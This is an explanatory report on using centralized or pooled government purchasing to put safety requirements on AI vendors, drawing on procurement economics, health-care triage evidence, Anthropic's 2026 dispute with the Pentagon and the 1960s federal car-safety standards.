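# Centralized and fragmented procurement as a way to put safety requirements into AI systems

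## What is centralized buying, and how can a purchase carry a safety requirement?

Public procurement is the buying that governments, armed forces, public hospitals and cities do from outside suppliers. It comes to about 13% of GDP in the mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Some of that money now buys AI systems, for tasks such as sorting patients or screening benefit claims. The purchase contract can require things of the supplier that no statute does, such as testing the system on particular cases, handing over the results, or undoing a bad update. Purchasing is therefore a possible way to make AI safer, even for governments that cannot or will not legislate. It may work better when one large body buys for many users, or when each user buys for itself.

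In the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Public Procurement*, the "procurement cycle" runs from working out what the buyer needs, through competition, payment and contract management, to later monitoring and audit. Much of what matters for safety happens after the contract is signed.

A central purchasing body handles some purchasing work for other public bodies. As defined in the OECD's *Central purchasing bodies* (2015), it may buy goods for them, award contracts for them, or only conclude framework agreements, which fix the approved suppliers and the terms for later orders. A country can therefore have "centralized" buying even if the central body spends nothing on goods and each hospital pays for its own orders.

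Governments centralize buying largely to get better prices and less paperwork. Economists call the advantage buyer power, which Dobson and Waterson (1998) defined for Britain's competition authority as the ability to get better terms than other buyers get, or than normal competition would give. The extreme case is monopsony, a market with a single buyer. In *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels*, May and Lee (2022) reserve that term for one buyer, or a few, facing many small sellers. They use "bargaining power" when sellers are also few and strong, and the outcome then depends on what each side can do if the talks fail. For example, a large hospital group has more influence over a start-up that sells only to hospitals than over a company with millions of other customers, which can refuse the group's terms.

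Assurance is evidence that a system does what the buyer requires. The developer, the organisation that uses the system, or an independent tester can produce it. Self-attestation means the vendor states that it complies and nobody outside the company checks.

Capture is the drift of a public body toward serving the firms it buys from or oversees. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test for regulators, under which policy must turn away from the public interest repeatedly and "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in Philip Wallach's review of their work). Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define, and suggests the laws a legislature has passed as one measure of it. For a public buyer, the measure could be the requirements it published before it met the vendors.

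### One requirement, from specification to remedy

Suppose a hospital wants software to help with triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. It fears missed emergencies, so it decides that the model may miss no more than 5% of them. (The 5% is only an illustration. The evidence below is real.)

**Specification.** The hospital has to say what the 5% is a percentage of. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed field studies of such tools and found rates of "under-triage", the rating of urgent cases as less urgent than they are, from 2% to 17.2%. Part of the spread probably comes from definitions, since the 2% figure includes only missed urgencies that could have caused harm. The rate also depends on which patients are counted. In a Dutch study in the review, an app under-triaged 14 of 126 patients,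 compared with a telephone nurse's assessment. That is 11% of all patients, but about 16% of those whom the nurse would have told to call a doctor. A vendor could therefore meet a 15% cap measured across all patients and exceed the same cap measured across only those who needed a doctor.

The hospital also needs to set a limit on false alarms, because a model could meet any limit on missed emergencies by labeling every patient an emergency. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* shows the trade-off in a Dutch tool for trauma patients. The tool caught 91.3% of severe injuries at a setting that raised false alarms for half of the other patients, and 85.2% at a setting that raised them for 35% of them.

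The hospital also needs to decide who is right when the model and the staff disagree. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* reports mis-triage rates between 14.5% and 33% even in emergency departments that use established triage systems. A hospital that treats its past decisions as correct builds those errors into the test.

Vendors submit evidence with their bids, but it may be thin. Alamoudi's team searched more than a decade of publications and found four eligible studies, all of rule-based tools rather than machine-learning or generative systems. None reported accuracy separately by patients' age, sex, ethnicity or income. One tool caught every emergency, but there were only ten. A tool that misses one emergency in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

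A careful buyer would ask for more. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening* lists, among other things, independent validation on outside patients and separate results for each demographic group. This information can be hard to get. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) records complaints from testing firms that developers withhold information, sometimes citing commercial confidentiality. Staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) meet the same refusals, and *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* (Evans, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that buyers can see these refusals as evasion.

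Under the British rules that Evans and colleagues describe, a buyer awarding a contract checks bids against minimum criteria, then scores those that pass against desirable ones. If the 5% cap is a minimum criterion, any vendor that fails it is excluded. If it is one scored item among many, a bidder can make up for failing it with a low price. The hospital also needs an acceptance condition, which *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a clause that fixes how the buyer will verify a property before the system goes live.

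The requirement can also be cut before the contract is final, or never be written in. For the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate and 2.4% as addressing fairness or accountability. These shares don't measure how strong the provisions are, since one good clause can matter more than fifty routine ones, but they suggest that most buyers ask for little. A vendor can also accept a requirement and then disclaim it. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Ontario's guidance on AI scribes (software that drafts notes of a consultation) advises health providers to be wary of vendors that exclude "high-risk contexts" from the intended use, because health care is usually a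 high-risk context.

A hospital can run an acceptance test, trying the model on old cases before it is used on patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) did this at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, giving seven language models from 2025 the records of 39,375 past visits and comparing their answers with the doctors' decisions. In choosing the right clinic, GPT-5's "Thinking" mode scored 0.416 and its "Instant" mode 0.229, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A contract that names only GPT-5 therefore leaves open which mode the hospital has bought. The study also excluded answers in an unusable format, up to 9.6% of cases for one model. On a live ward, somebody would have to decide whether such answers count as misses.

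Small buyers have trouble collecting enough cases to test a system. To show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%, the hospital needs at least 59 emergencies without a miss, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. With one miss, it needs 93. In the Dutch trauma data, 3.1% of patients had severe injuries, and at that rate the hospital would need about 1,900 patients to find 59 emergencies. One tester working for many hospitals could collect them quickly. But Evans and colleagues warn that a good result in one place does not guarantee a good result in another, so pooled testing cannot wholly replace local testing.

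**Monitoring after updates.** If the vendor replaces the model four months after it passes, the 5% figure describes software that the hospital no longer runs. Performance can also decline without an update when the mix of patients changes, which engineers call drift. Abbasi and colleagues would have the contract include notice of changes in behaviour and an approval process for new versions. Contracts often don't define the duty to monitor drift, which *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* lists among the reasons that AI purchases in health care fail.

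Outsiders can seldom tell whether a buyer monitored a contract after signing it. All 40 governments in a 2024 OECD survey published tender notices, but only 13% published progress reports and only 13% published final audits. About 73% exempted defence and national security purchases from transparency rules. Buyers may still monitor contracts without publishing the results, but the public record shows much more about what they asked for than about what they got.

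**Remedy.** If the miss rate climbs to 9%, the hospital needs a way to respond. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists rights that include pausing the system, returning to an earlier version where feasible, and ending the contract and moving to another service. All of these depend on proof, so the hospital also needs access to logs and version histories. They also depend on having an alternative. A hospital that has rebuilt its admissions desk around one product and cannot get its data out will hesitate to use its right to end the contract, a problem known as vendor lock-in. A refund clause is worth little if the vendor has gone out of business, which is a real risk in a market where, by Evans and colleagues' account, most sellers are small firms.

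### Who pays, who writes the terms, who tests

The hospital in the example paid, wrote the terms, and did the testing itself. It could have handed over any of these three jobs and kept the others.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who writes the terms | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military department | The department | The department, under common defence rules | The department's own test organisations, or the vendor |
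| NHS hospital using a framework agreement | Usually the hospital or its region | The framework's host, with local additions | The host screens suppliers; the hospital makes its own checks |
| NHS stroke-imaging framework | Central NHS funds | The framework's host | The host screens suppliers |
| Shared contract among US states | Each government that joins | The lead state | The lead state compares bids; later checks fall to each user |
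| City buying alone | The city | The city, or the vendor's standard form | The city, if it has the staff |

The military department is closest to full centralization, though its branches and commands still make many separate purchases. The NHS is mostly not a single buyer, though it looks like one from abroad. Evans and colleagues describe a network in which hospital trusts and regional bodies do much of the buying, with framework agreements covering about £25 billion of the £30 billion spent each year on outside products. Local buyers also rewrite the national assurance forms to match their own risk tolerance. They don't share the changes because they fear looking like outliers, so vendors answer similar questions many times and buyers don't learn from each other's questions.

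The pattern changed when the funding was also central. The framework for AI software that reads stroke scans, launched in March 2022, came with national funding, and the software reached all 107 stroke centres in England. This is strong evidence that central funding spreads a product, but it doesn't show whether the product is safe. Any flaws in the software would have spread just as widely.

A shared contract centralizes the terms of a purchase but not the money. One US state runs the competition and negotiates, and other states and cities adopt the result without repeating the work, much as federal agencies order through contracts already negotiated by the General Services Administration, the central civilian buyer. Kim and Kesari point out that this saves effort but can also lock many governments into the same weak terms. Some arrangements are looser and share only templates. ChileCompra,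 Chile's central purchasing body, issues standard bidding templates for AI projects, with requirements on transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José founded in 2023, shares templates among American public agencies that still buy separately. In Canada, a national body has centralized vetting. Canada Health Infoway published a list of nine approved AI scribe vendors after a competition, though Saskatchewan still warns its health organizations that many scribe contracts follow federal privacy law and not the province's own.

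### How a buyer differs from a regulator

A buyer's safety requirement binds only the firms that want its business, whereas a regulator's rule binds every seller in its jurisdiction. A vendor that dislikes the 5% cap can decline to bid and sell the same model to another hospital, and the first hospital cannot prevent the sale.

In exchange, the buyer can act faster and set more precise requirements. It doesn't need new legislation, which is much of the appeal for Kim and Kesari. A hospital can also set a numerical requirement for its own wards, while a regulator has to find one that suits every ward in the country. Where a triage tool counts as a medical device, the law sets minimum requirements, and the hospital can add stricter ones in its contract.

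Unlike a regulator, a buyer that wants a safer product also has to obtain one that works, on time and at a tolerable price. The OECD calls this the primary objective, and recommends that governments weigh any "secondary policy objectives", such as innovation or green growth, against it. The safety of the hospital's own patients is part of the primary objective, but making the model safer for everybody else's patients is not, so the hospital has little reason to pay for it. A national buyer is responsible for many more of the people who would benefit, which is one of the better arguments for centralizing.

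### What "more effective" means

A purchasing arrangement can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, so a comparison needs four separate tests.

- **The vendor accepts the requirement.** It signs with the 5% cap in the contract, and neither withdraws nor negotiates the clause away.
- **Somebody checks.** The hospital or an independent tester measures the miss rate, and measures it again after updates. Self-attestation does not pass.
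- **The product changes.** The vendor retrains the model, adjusts its threshold or adds a safeguard because of the clause. If the model already missed only 3% of emergencies, the contract has documented its safety without improving it.
- **The change reaches other customers.** The vendor puts the improved model into the version it sells to everyone, and does not keep it as a special configuration for one demanding client.

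Acceptance is the easiest of these to observe, but only 38% of the governments in the OECD's survey publish signed contracts. To observe the fourth, an investigator would have to compare what the same vendor supplies to different customers before and after the clause.

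## Does a bigger buyer have more power over AI vendors?

A hospital that writes a 5% cap on missed emergencies into its contract is asking the vendor to spend money. The vendor will agree if refusing would cost it more. As a rule of thumb, it complies when

*p* × *B* > *C* + *L*

Here *B* is the profit the vendor expects from the buyer, including future orders, and *p* is the chance that the buyer will leave if the vendor refuses. Their product is the profit at stake. *C* is the cost of complying, and *L* is the profit the vendor would lose on its other customers by complying.

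Suppose ten hospitals use the same triage software, and each brings the vendor $0.5 million in profit. They all want a test package, with independent validation and a new test after every update, which would cost the vendor $3 million. Assume for now that a hospital will leave if it doesn't get the package, and that no other customer cares either way. If one hospital asks alone, the vendor refuses, because it would lose only $0.5 million. If all ten buy together, refusing would lose the vendor $5 million, so it accepts and keeps $2 million. The vendor makes more by accepting than by refusing whenever at least seven of the hospitals buy together.

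If all ten hospitals separately refused to buy without the package, the vendor would lose the same $5 million. Separate buyers fail because none can count on the others to hold out, and each does best if it signs while the rest insist. They also tend to ask for different things, like the NHS buyers who rewrite the national assurance forms. Ten different packages at $3 million each would cost $30 million, which no vendor would spend to keep $5 million. A central body therefore helps partly by committing all the buyers to the same threat and partly by getting them to ask for the same test, though it can do the latter without buying anything.

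Small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer:

| Situation | Profit at stake | Cost of complying plus profit lost elsewhere | Vendor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, sure to leave | $0.5m | $3m | Refuses |
| Ten together, sure to leave | $5m | $3m | Accepts |
| Ten together, with a 50% chance of leaving | $2.5m | $3m | Refuses |
| Ten together, unable to do without the product | $0 | $3m | Refuses |
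| Ten together, with separate testing at each site for $0.6m | $5m | $6m | Refuses |
| Ten together, where the tests expose a flaw that loses $2.5m elsewhere | $5m | $5.5m | Refuses |

Pooling helps with costs that the vendor pays once, but not with costs that rise with every hospital, such as local testing, because those costs grow as fast as the profit at stake. The last row is a problem for safety, since the most valuable tests are the ones that might find a problem. *L* can also be negative if other customers turn out to want the safer product, as car buyers eventually did with airbags.

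The fourth row is the most important. Suppose the hospitals have built their admissions desks around the software and would lose $20 million by switching. The vendor knows they will renew, so *p* is close to zero, and a hundred such hospitals would have no more power than ten. But the ten could still buy the package outright for $0.3 million each, which no single hospital would do alone. Size therefore helps them share the cost of the package, even when it doesn't help them make the vendor pay for it.

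### Monopsony and bargaining

The textbook theory of monopsony explains buyer power differently. Suppose ten workshops can each make one unit of a product, the first for $1, the second for $2, and so on up to $10. Each unit is worth $10 to any buyer. If many buyers compete, they bid the price up to $10 and all ten workshops sell. A sole buyer that pays every workshop the same price would have to pay the first five more to attract a sixth. It does best by buying five units at $5, for a gain of $25, because six units at $6 would bring only $24.

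A sole buyer can lower the price by buying less because its suppliers have nobody else to sell to. This describes a lone mill surrounded by farms much better than a government facing a large AI developer. Bargaining models fit the government's case better, and a bigger buyer does not always do better in them.

Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020) review these models in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*. In the models by Chipty and Snyder (1999) and Inderst and Wey (2007), buyers face a single supplier, and whether a bigger buyer has more power depends on how the supplier's costs grow. For example, suppose three hospitals each value a service at $4 million, and each bargain splits the gain equally between buyer and supplier. A hospital that bargains alone assumes that the other two will sign, so the gain it splits depends on the supplier's cost of adding one more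 customer.

Suppose three hospitals each value an AI system at $4 million, and buyer and supplier split the gain from any deal evenly. If the supplier's total cost is $1 million for one customer, $3 million for two and $6 million for three, the third customer adds $3 million in costs. The gain from serving it is $1 million, so each hospital bargaining alone as the third customer pays $3.5 million. As a group, the hospitals bargain over a total value of $12 million and a total cost of $6 million, so they pay $9 million. Joining together lowers the price to $3 million each. If total costs are instead $3 million, $5 million and $6 million, the third customer adds only $1 million. A hospital alone then pays $2.5 million, and joining together raises the price, because the group still pays $3 million each.

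AI vendors can be in both positions. A developer that is short of computing capacity pays more for each extra customer, as Anthropic seems to have done in the third quarter of 2026. The company blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. A safety test costs less per customer as the number of customers grows, because the vendor pays for it once and can then show the results to everybody. Every hospital would like to ask last, after the others have paid, but if all of them wait, the vendor never runs the test.

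Dubois and colleagues also describe a model by Inderst and Montez (2019) in which size makes buyer and seller more dependent on each other. A large buyer has trouble finding another seller with enough to sell, and the seller has trouble replacing a large buyer, so the price can move either way. In Dubois and colleagues' own model, pooling lowers prices whatever the supplier's cost structure. But they assume that separate buyers accept the price on offer and bargain only once they join together. That assumption fits small clinics buying generic drugs better than it fits a US military department, which already bargains.

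### What happened to prices when buyers joined together

Italy created a central purchasing agency, Consip, in 2000. It negotiates framework agreements for ordinary goods such as laptops and paper, and for most of its early years most public bodies could choose whether to use them. Economists could therefore compare bodies that bought the same goods in different ways.

In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) studied why some bodies paid so much more than others. They distinguished active waste, which benefits the official, for example through a bribe, from passive waste, which benefits nobody, such as the cost of red tape. Since a survey is unlikely to uncover bribes, they inferred the cause from which bodies used Consip. A corrupt official has a reason to avoid the agency and stay with the supplier who pays him, whereas an official who is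 merely bad at buying should welcome it. If the bodies that overpay are also the ones that use Consip, the cause is more likely to be incompetence. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti attributed 83% of the estimated waste to passive causes.

Their 2008 working paper also found that ministries and other parts of the central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous public bodies, with local governments in between. A large, central organisation can evidently still buy badly. Consip probably helped because it was good at buying as well as big.

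Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* by looking only at purchases made outside Consip. They used 3,794 purchases of 13 kinds of goods by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005. Consip entered the market for each good at a different time, so they could compare price changes in markets it had entered with those in markets it had not. After Consip entered, prices fell by 22% on average for bodies that still bought alone.

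There were two plausible reasons for the savings. One is that a body that can switch to Consip's agreement can threaten to leave its own supplier. The other is that a body that has seen Consip's price knows what the goods should cost. Lotti and colleagues used the gaps between agreements to distinguish the two. A body can make the threat only while an agreement is running, but it still knows the price after the agreement expires. Prices did not seem to rise when agreements lapsed, which suggests that information explains the savings. The savings also came mostly from complicated goods, such as laptops and projectors, and from the less competent buyers, who had the most to learn.

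I think this is the most useful result in the price literature for AI safety. It suggests that a central body could help buyers who never use its contracts by publishing its requirements and test results. But test results may be harder to compare between buyers than prices, because patients differ from one hospital to the next.

The same study suggests that some of the saving from buying through Consip may reflect lower quality. Earlier work had estimated the direct saving at 28%. That figure was too low because the comparison group had also been getting cheaper goods, and correcting for this raised it to 37%. When Lotti and colleagues also accounted for brands, it fell to 20%. So nearly half of the corrected saving seems to have come from buying different brands. These figures don't show whether those brands were worse, but a study that looked only at price would have counted the whole 37%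 as a gain.

Outside Italy, the savings depend heavily on the number of sellers. Dubois and colleagues studied sales of 40 drugs in seven low- and middle-income countries from 2015 to 2017. In some of these countries, public bodies bought certain drugs both centrally and separately, so the study could compare prices for the same drug. Central public buying cut prices by 15% on average. The saving shrank as the sellers became more concentrated, and vanished above a concentration index of 46%. The index adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares, so a market with one seller scores 100%, one with two equal sellers 50%, and one with three equal sellers 33%.

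Most of those drugs had generic competitors, but AI models have comparable competition only in some markets. A hospital may find dozens of vendors of note-taking software, while a military command may find only one with a model cleared for secret networks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that until recently Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The concentration index for that market was therefore 100%, even though the Pentagon is one of the world's largest buyers.

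*Drivers of public procurement prices* (Allende, Atal and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in more than 800,000 drug purchases by public agencies in Chile. Buyers at the 90th percentile of prices paid about 16% more for the same product than buyers at the 10th. But market structure explained three times as much of the price variation as the buyer's identity did. When patents expired, about 2.4 new sellers entered on average and prices fell by 28% within four years, or nearly 12% per new seller. A government that wants leverage over AI vendors may do better by keeping several of them competing than by merging its purchasing offices.

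Results elsewhere are mixed. Dubois and colleagues cite two studies of HIV drugs that used the same international price data. One found that pooled buying cut the price of one drug by 16 to 19%, and the other found that volume had no effect on the prices of twelve drugs. They also cite work from Brazil in which adding buyers who were less likely to pay on time could raise the price for the whole group.

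### Delivery times, and a finding that changed

Lower prices could come with worse service. In 2016 Italy made hospitals buy certain medical devices through central bodies, while they kept buying others themselves. Clark, Coviello and De Leverano compared the two groups of devices in Lazio, the region around Rome, before and after the change.

The 2021 version, *Centralized Procurement and Delivery Times*, covered 6,696 purchases of simple items such as syringes and dressings. Prices fell by about 15%, but deliveries took about 20% longer (2.5 days on an average of 12), and the number of suppliers fell. The 2024 version, *The impact of centralization on procurement outcomes and market structure*, covered 176,062 orders for 1,980 devices. Prices fell by 14%, the delay was no longer statistically significant, and the number of suppliers rose.

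The later version deserves more weight because it uses far more data. But the larger sample does not obviously explain the change, since the 2021 version also tested a broader set of devices and found the delay there too. The 2024 text even contains a leftover sentence that presents longer deliveries as the study's own finding. The price effect held up between versions, but the side effects did not. This is a reason for caution about any single estimate of how centralization affects quality, which is harder to measure than delivery dates.

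Clark and colleagues attribute the rise in suppliers to the authorities dividing big contracts into lots, so that several firms could win. But the additional suppliers were all large firms, and the share of large firms rose by 7.4%. A costly test package could similarly favor large AI vendors, because a company with $200 million in sales can absorb $3 million of testing more easily than a start-up with $4 million in sales, which could not absorb it at all.

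### Why a lower price is easier to win than a safer product

The price studies show that large buyers can win a bigger share of the gains from a sale, but not that they can get vendors to do expensive work. Anyone can check a price on the invoice on the first day, while a miss rate takes dozens of emergencies to measure and the vendor can change it with an update. A discount leaves money with the buyer and uses up no resources, whereas testing takes the time of engineers and doctors.

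As a rough estimate, if the ten hospitals each pay the vendor $2 million a year, a 15% discount would save them $3 million, exactly the cost of the test package. A buyer group could use its bargaining power to get a discount or testing, but probably not both in full. Most groups seem to want the discount. Parmaksiz, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of pooled procurement of medicines and vaccines*, collected 44 empirical studies, and in 28 of them containing costs was a stated aim of pooling. They also concluded that the buying body needs its own technical capacity and independence. For AI, this would mean having people who can design and run tests, as well as people who can negotiate.

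Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, shows what can happen when a very large payer concentrates on price. It pays for home equipment such as wheelchairs, oxygen machines and insulin pumps. From 2009 it cut what it paid for some categories, first by a fixed percentage and later through auctions, until average prices were 61% lower than in the categories it left alone. *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts* (Ji and Rogers, 2024) compared the two groups using more than 20 years of data.

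In the affected categories, manufacturers filed 75% fewer patents and submitted 25% fewer new devices to the US regulator. More of them outsourced production, especially abroad. The share of devices that needed repair or replacement tripled, from about 0.4% to 1.2%. Reports of harm to patients also rose, even though patients used less of the equipment, and the increase was concentrated among manufacturers that had outsourced production.

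Medicare paid by type of product and paid nothing extra for a better one, so suppliers that had to win auctions on price had a strong incentive to look for cheaper devices. An AI buyer that scored bids mostly on price per user would create the same incentive, and a bigger buyer would create a stronger one. Ji and Rogers estimate that the value of the lost inventions may exceed the savings, though they present this calculation as only suggestive. The finding on repairs and harm matters more here because it shows that a safety regulator was not enough to stop quality from slipping.

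Purchasing can also push inventors toward particular kinds of quality. *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (Clemens and Rogers, 2023) studies artificial limbs in two wars. In the US Civil War, the Union government paid a fixed $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm. A leading maker said a leg cost him $150 to produce. A board of physicians decided which models were serviceable, and each soldier chose among the approved makers. By the First World War, military doctors had far more say over what a veteran wore, and their priority was getting him back to work.

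Clemens and Rogers read 1,200 patents and recorded what each inventor emphasised, such as cost, comfort or appearance, then trained a machine-learning model to classify about 745,000 more. Across the Civil War and the First World War, patents for artificial limbs rose to roughly two and a half times the level that other technologies would suggest. During the Civil War, the share that stressed cheaper or simpler production more than doubled from 16%. Patents for artificial arms, for which the Union paid less relative to cost, shifted further toward cheap production than patents for legs did. The share moved much less in the First World War, when the US government mostly used contracts that covered a firm's costs.

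Inventors stressed comfort more in the Civil War, when soldiers picked their own artificial limbs, and less in the First World War, when doctors picked them. In the later war, inventors turned to attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking. The evidence covers only two wars and 814 limb patents, and the American increase in work attachments was on the edge of statistical significance, though British patents support it. Many veterans also later preferred cash to a replacement limb. Still, the history closely matches the patents.

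A powerful buyer seems to get more of what it values, which may differ from what the product's users value. A health ministry might reward AI triage software for shortening queues, while patients care more about missed emergencies. The Civil War arrangement for buying artificial limbs was only partly centralized. The government set the price it would pay, a board of physicians approved models, and thousands of soldiers chose among them. A central body could similarly approve several AI products and leave the choice to hospitals.

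### How much government business is worth to AI vendors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the easiest large vendor to check, because in 2026 it sued the US government and published a prospectus for selling its shares. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a summary by Reuters, its executives told a federal court in March that they expected more than $500 million a year in recurring revenue from the public sector. More than $150 million a year was tied to the Defense Department.

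In the same month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, above $19 billion. The public sector therefore accounted for about 2.6% of revenue, and the Defense Department for about 0.8%. The run rate had been roughly $14 billion a few weeks earlier, so the increase alone was about ten times what Anthropic expected to earn from the whole public sector in a year.

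The gap has since widened, unless government sales have grown just as fast. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, while the public-sector revenue forecast in March works out to $125 million a quarter. The Pentagon's $200 million contract with the company was worth little more than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, but the five largest together accounted for about a quarter, an average of about $1.7 billion each. If purchase volume alone gave buyers power over safety, these five customers would have more of it than the US government.

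With these figures, government purchases look large enough to get extra testing or a special configuration, but too small to force an unpopular change in the general product. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, $500 million in sales would bring in about $75 million in profit, and probably more, since losing a customer would not reduce the company's research costs. That easily covers a $3 million test package, so even a single large agency should be able to get one if the vendor believes it would otherwise leave. But if a requirement changed the model for everyone and drove away 1% of other customers, Anthropic would lose about $170 million in sales every quarter, more than the public sector brings in.

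The government's share could grow. Anthropic's public-sector run rate quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company projected several billion dollars from the sector within five years. A vendor that expects this growth will accept more demands now, so *B* in the formula includes future orders.

A national health system could probably get a small company that sells only to hospitals to accept any requirement the company can technically meet. But many such products run on a large developer's model. Though the small vendor can promise to report every change in behaviour, it learns about a change in the underlying model only if the developer tells it. A requirement on the vendor therefore works only as far as the developer agrees to support it. *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) describes a similar dependence.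 The design company Figma had built AI features for federal agencies on Claude, and warned investors that it might struggle to sell to the government if officials barred Anthropic.

### Access, reputation and legal powers

Some of a government's leverage has little to do with how much it buys. For example, it controls access to classified networks, where an approved vendor has few rivals. The limited competition gives vendors an incentive to sign a contract, but it can make the government dependent on them afterwards. Defense staff had come to rely on Anthropic's software, and Bloomberg Government noted that removing it could disrupt the military as well as the company.

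Other customers may also see a government contract as a sign that a vendor is trustworthy, and become wary if the vendor loses it. After the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, according to its court filings. Financial institutions held up negotiations worth about $180 million, and one customer halved a $10 million contract. The finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, more than ten times the recurring revenue at stake in the Defense Department's own contracts. Anthropic was suing, so it had reason to exaggerate the damage, and its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. The individual contracts are stronger evidence than the finance chief's estimate, and they suggest that a government can reduce a vendor's other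 sales by much more than it spends.

Some of that damage came from legal powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that officials had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company. In June 2026 the government went further and ordered Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected such orders to have a "chilling effect" on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. By October, Anthropic had warned in its share prospectus that the government's attitude could hurt its relations with customers, although Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely include such warnings.

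These powers are an argument for state authority more than for centralized buying. A government with fifty separate purchasing offices could issue the same orders, but a national hospital group would lack the authority to do so even with a single office. Courts can also limit these powers. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation.

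They can also work against safety as easily as for it. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government tried to use its leverage to remove restrictions that the company had placed on the use of its technology.

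## Has a government's purchasing ever made products safer for everyone?

At least three times, the US government has used its purchasing to get safety features that most products on sale lacked. Each time, some of the features it requested later reached other customers. It is harder to say whether the government's purchasing caused this, because Congress, regulators or vendors were often pushing for the same changes.

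### Safety devices on government cars

Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, began holding hearings on car safety in 1956. Two years later he proposed barring carmakers from shipping any car without "reasonable safety devices", but the proposal failed. His next, more modest bill required the General Services Administration (GSA) to list the safety features that a car needed before the government could buy it. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), the House passed the bill three times while the industry called it unnecessary. The Senate passed it only in 1964, when a committee chairman released it in return for Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for fishermen.

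The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 88-515* (1964), known as the Roberts Act, gave the General Services Administration (GSA) a year to publish safety standards for cars the government bought. Carmakers then had another year and 90 days before the government had to refuse cars that fell short. GSA published Federal Standard 515 on June 30, 1965, covering 17 devices, including padded dashboards, dual brakes, hazard flashers and steering columns that give way in a crash. The catalogue entry for the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) lists the standard's effective date as September 28, 1966. Nineteen days earlier, President Johnson had signed a law requiring safety standards for every new car, starting with the 1968 models. By the time GSA could refuse cars, carmakers therefore already expected general rules.

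Time's *Autos* reported that dual brakes, collapsible steering columns, flashers and extra padding were standard in almost all 1967 models, a year before the new law required anything. All four were on GSA's list, which first applied to the 1967 models.

That is a large effect for a small customer. *Vehicle Warranties* (1977), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, put the federal fleet at about 425,000 cars and trucks. Americans had registered 79 million cars in 1965, so the government owned at most about 0.5% of the vehicles on the road. Its share of new sales may have been higher if it replaced its cars more often than other owners did, but carmakers would hardly have redesigned every model to keep its business.

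The list probably mattered more because other people could use it. In hearings in July 1965, just after GSA published it, Senators Abraham Ribicoff and Robert Kennedy pressed carmakers to make the devices standard for everyone. General Motors then made six optional features standard on its 1966 cars, a change that Time attributed to pressure from Congress. Front seat belts had already become standard in January 1964, after a New York State law and before the Roberts Act, so carmakers evidently gave way to legislators even without a purchasing rule.

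Public anger was also a major reason the safety bill passed. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in a book, and General Motors later had to admit that it had hired investigators to look into him (Weingroff, 2021, *A Moment in Time*). The House passed the final bill by 365 votes to 0.

GSA's list did shape that law. Ribicoff and a fellow senator, Warren Magnuson, insisted on interim standards based on GSA's, so the new regulator had a starting point. Hansard (1966) records that a British minister told Parliament that October that the coming American rules might include some of the 26 features by then required of federal cars. GSA had mostly specified equipment, but Congress called for performance standards and left the method to the manufacturer. The list was easy for carmakers to accept because it consisted largely of options they already sold. Nader complained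 that GSA had let company engineers comment on it right up to printing.

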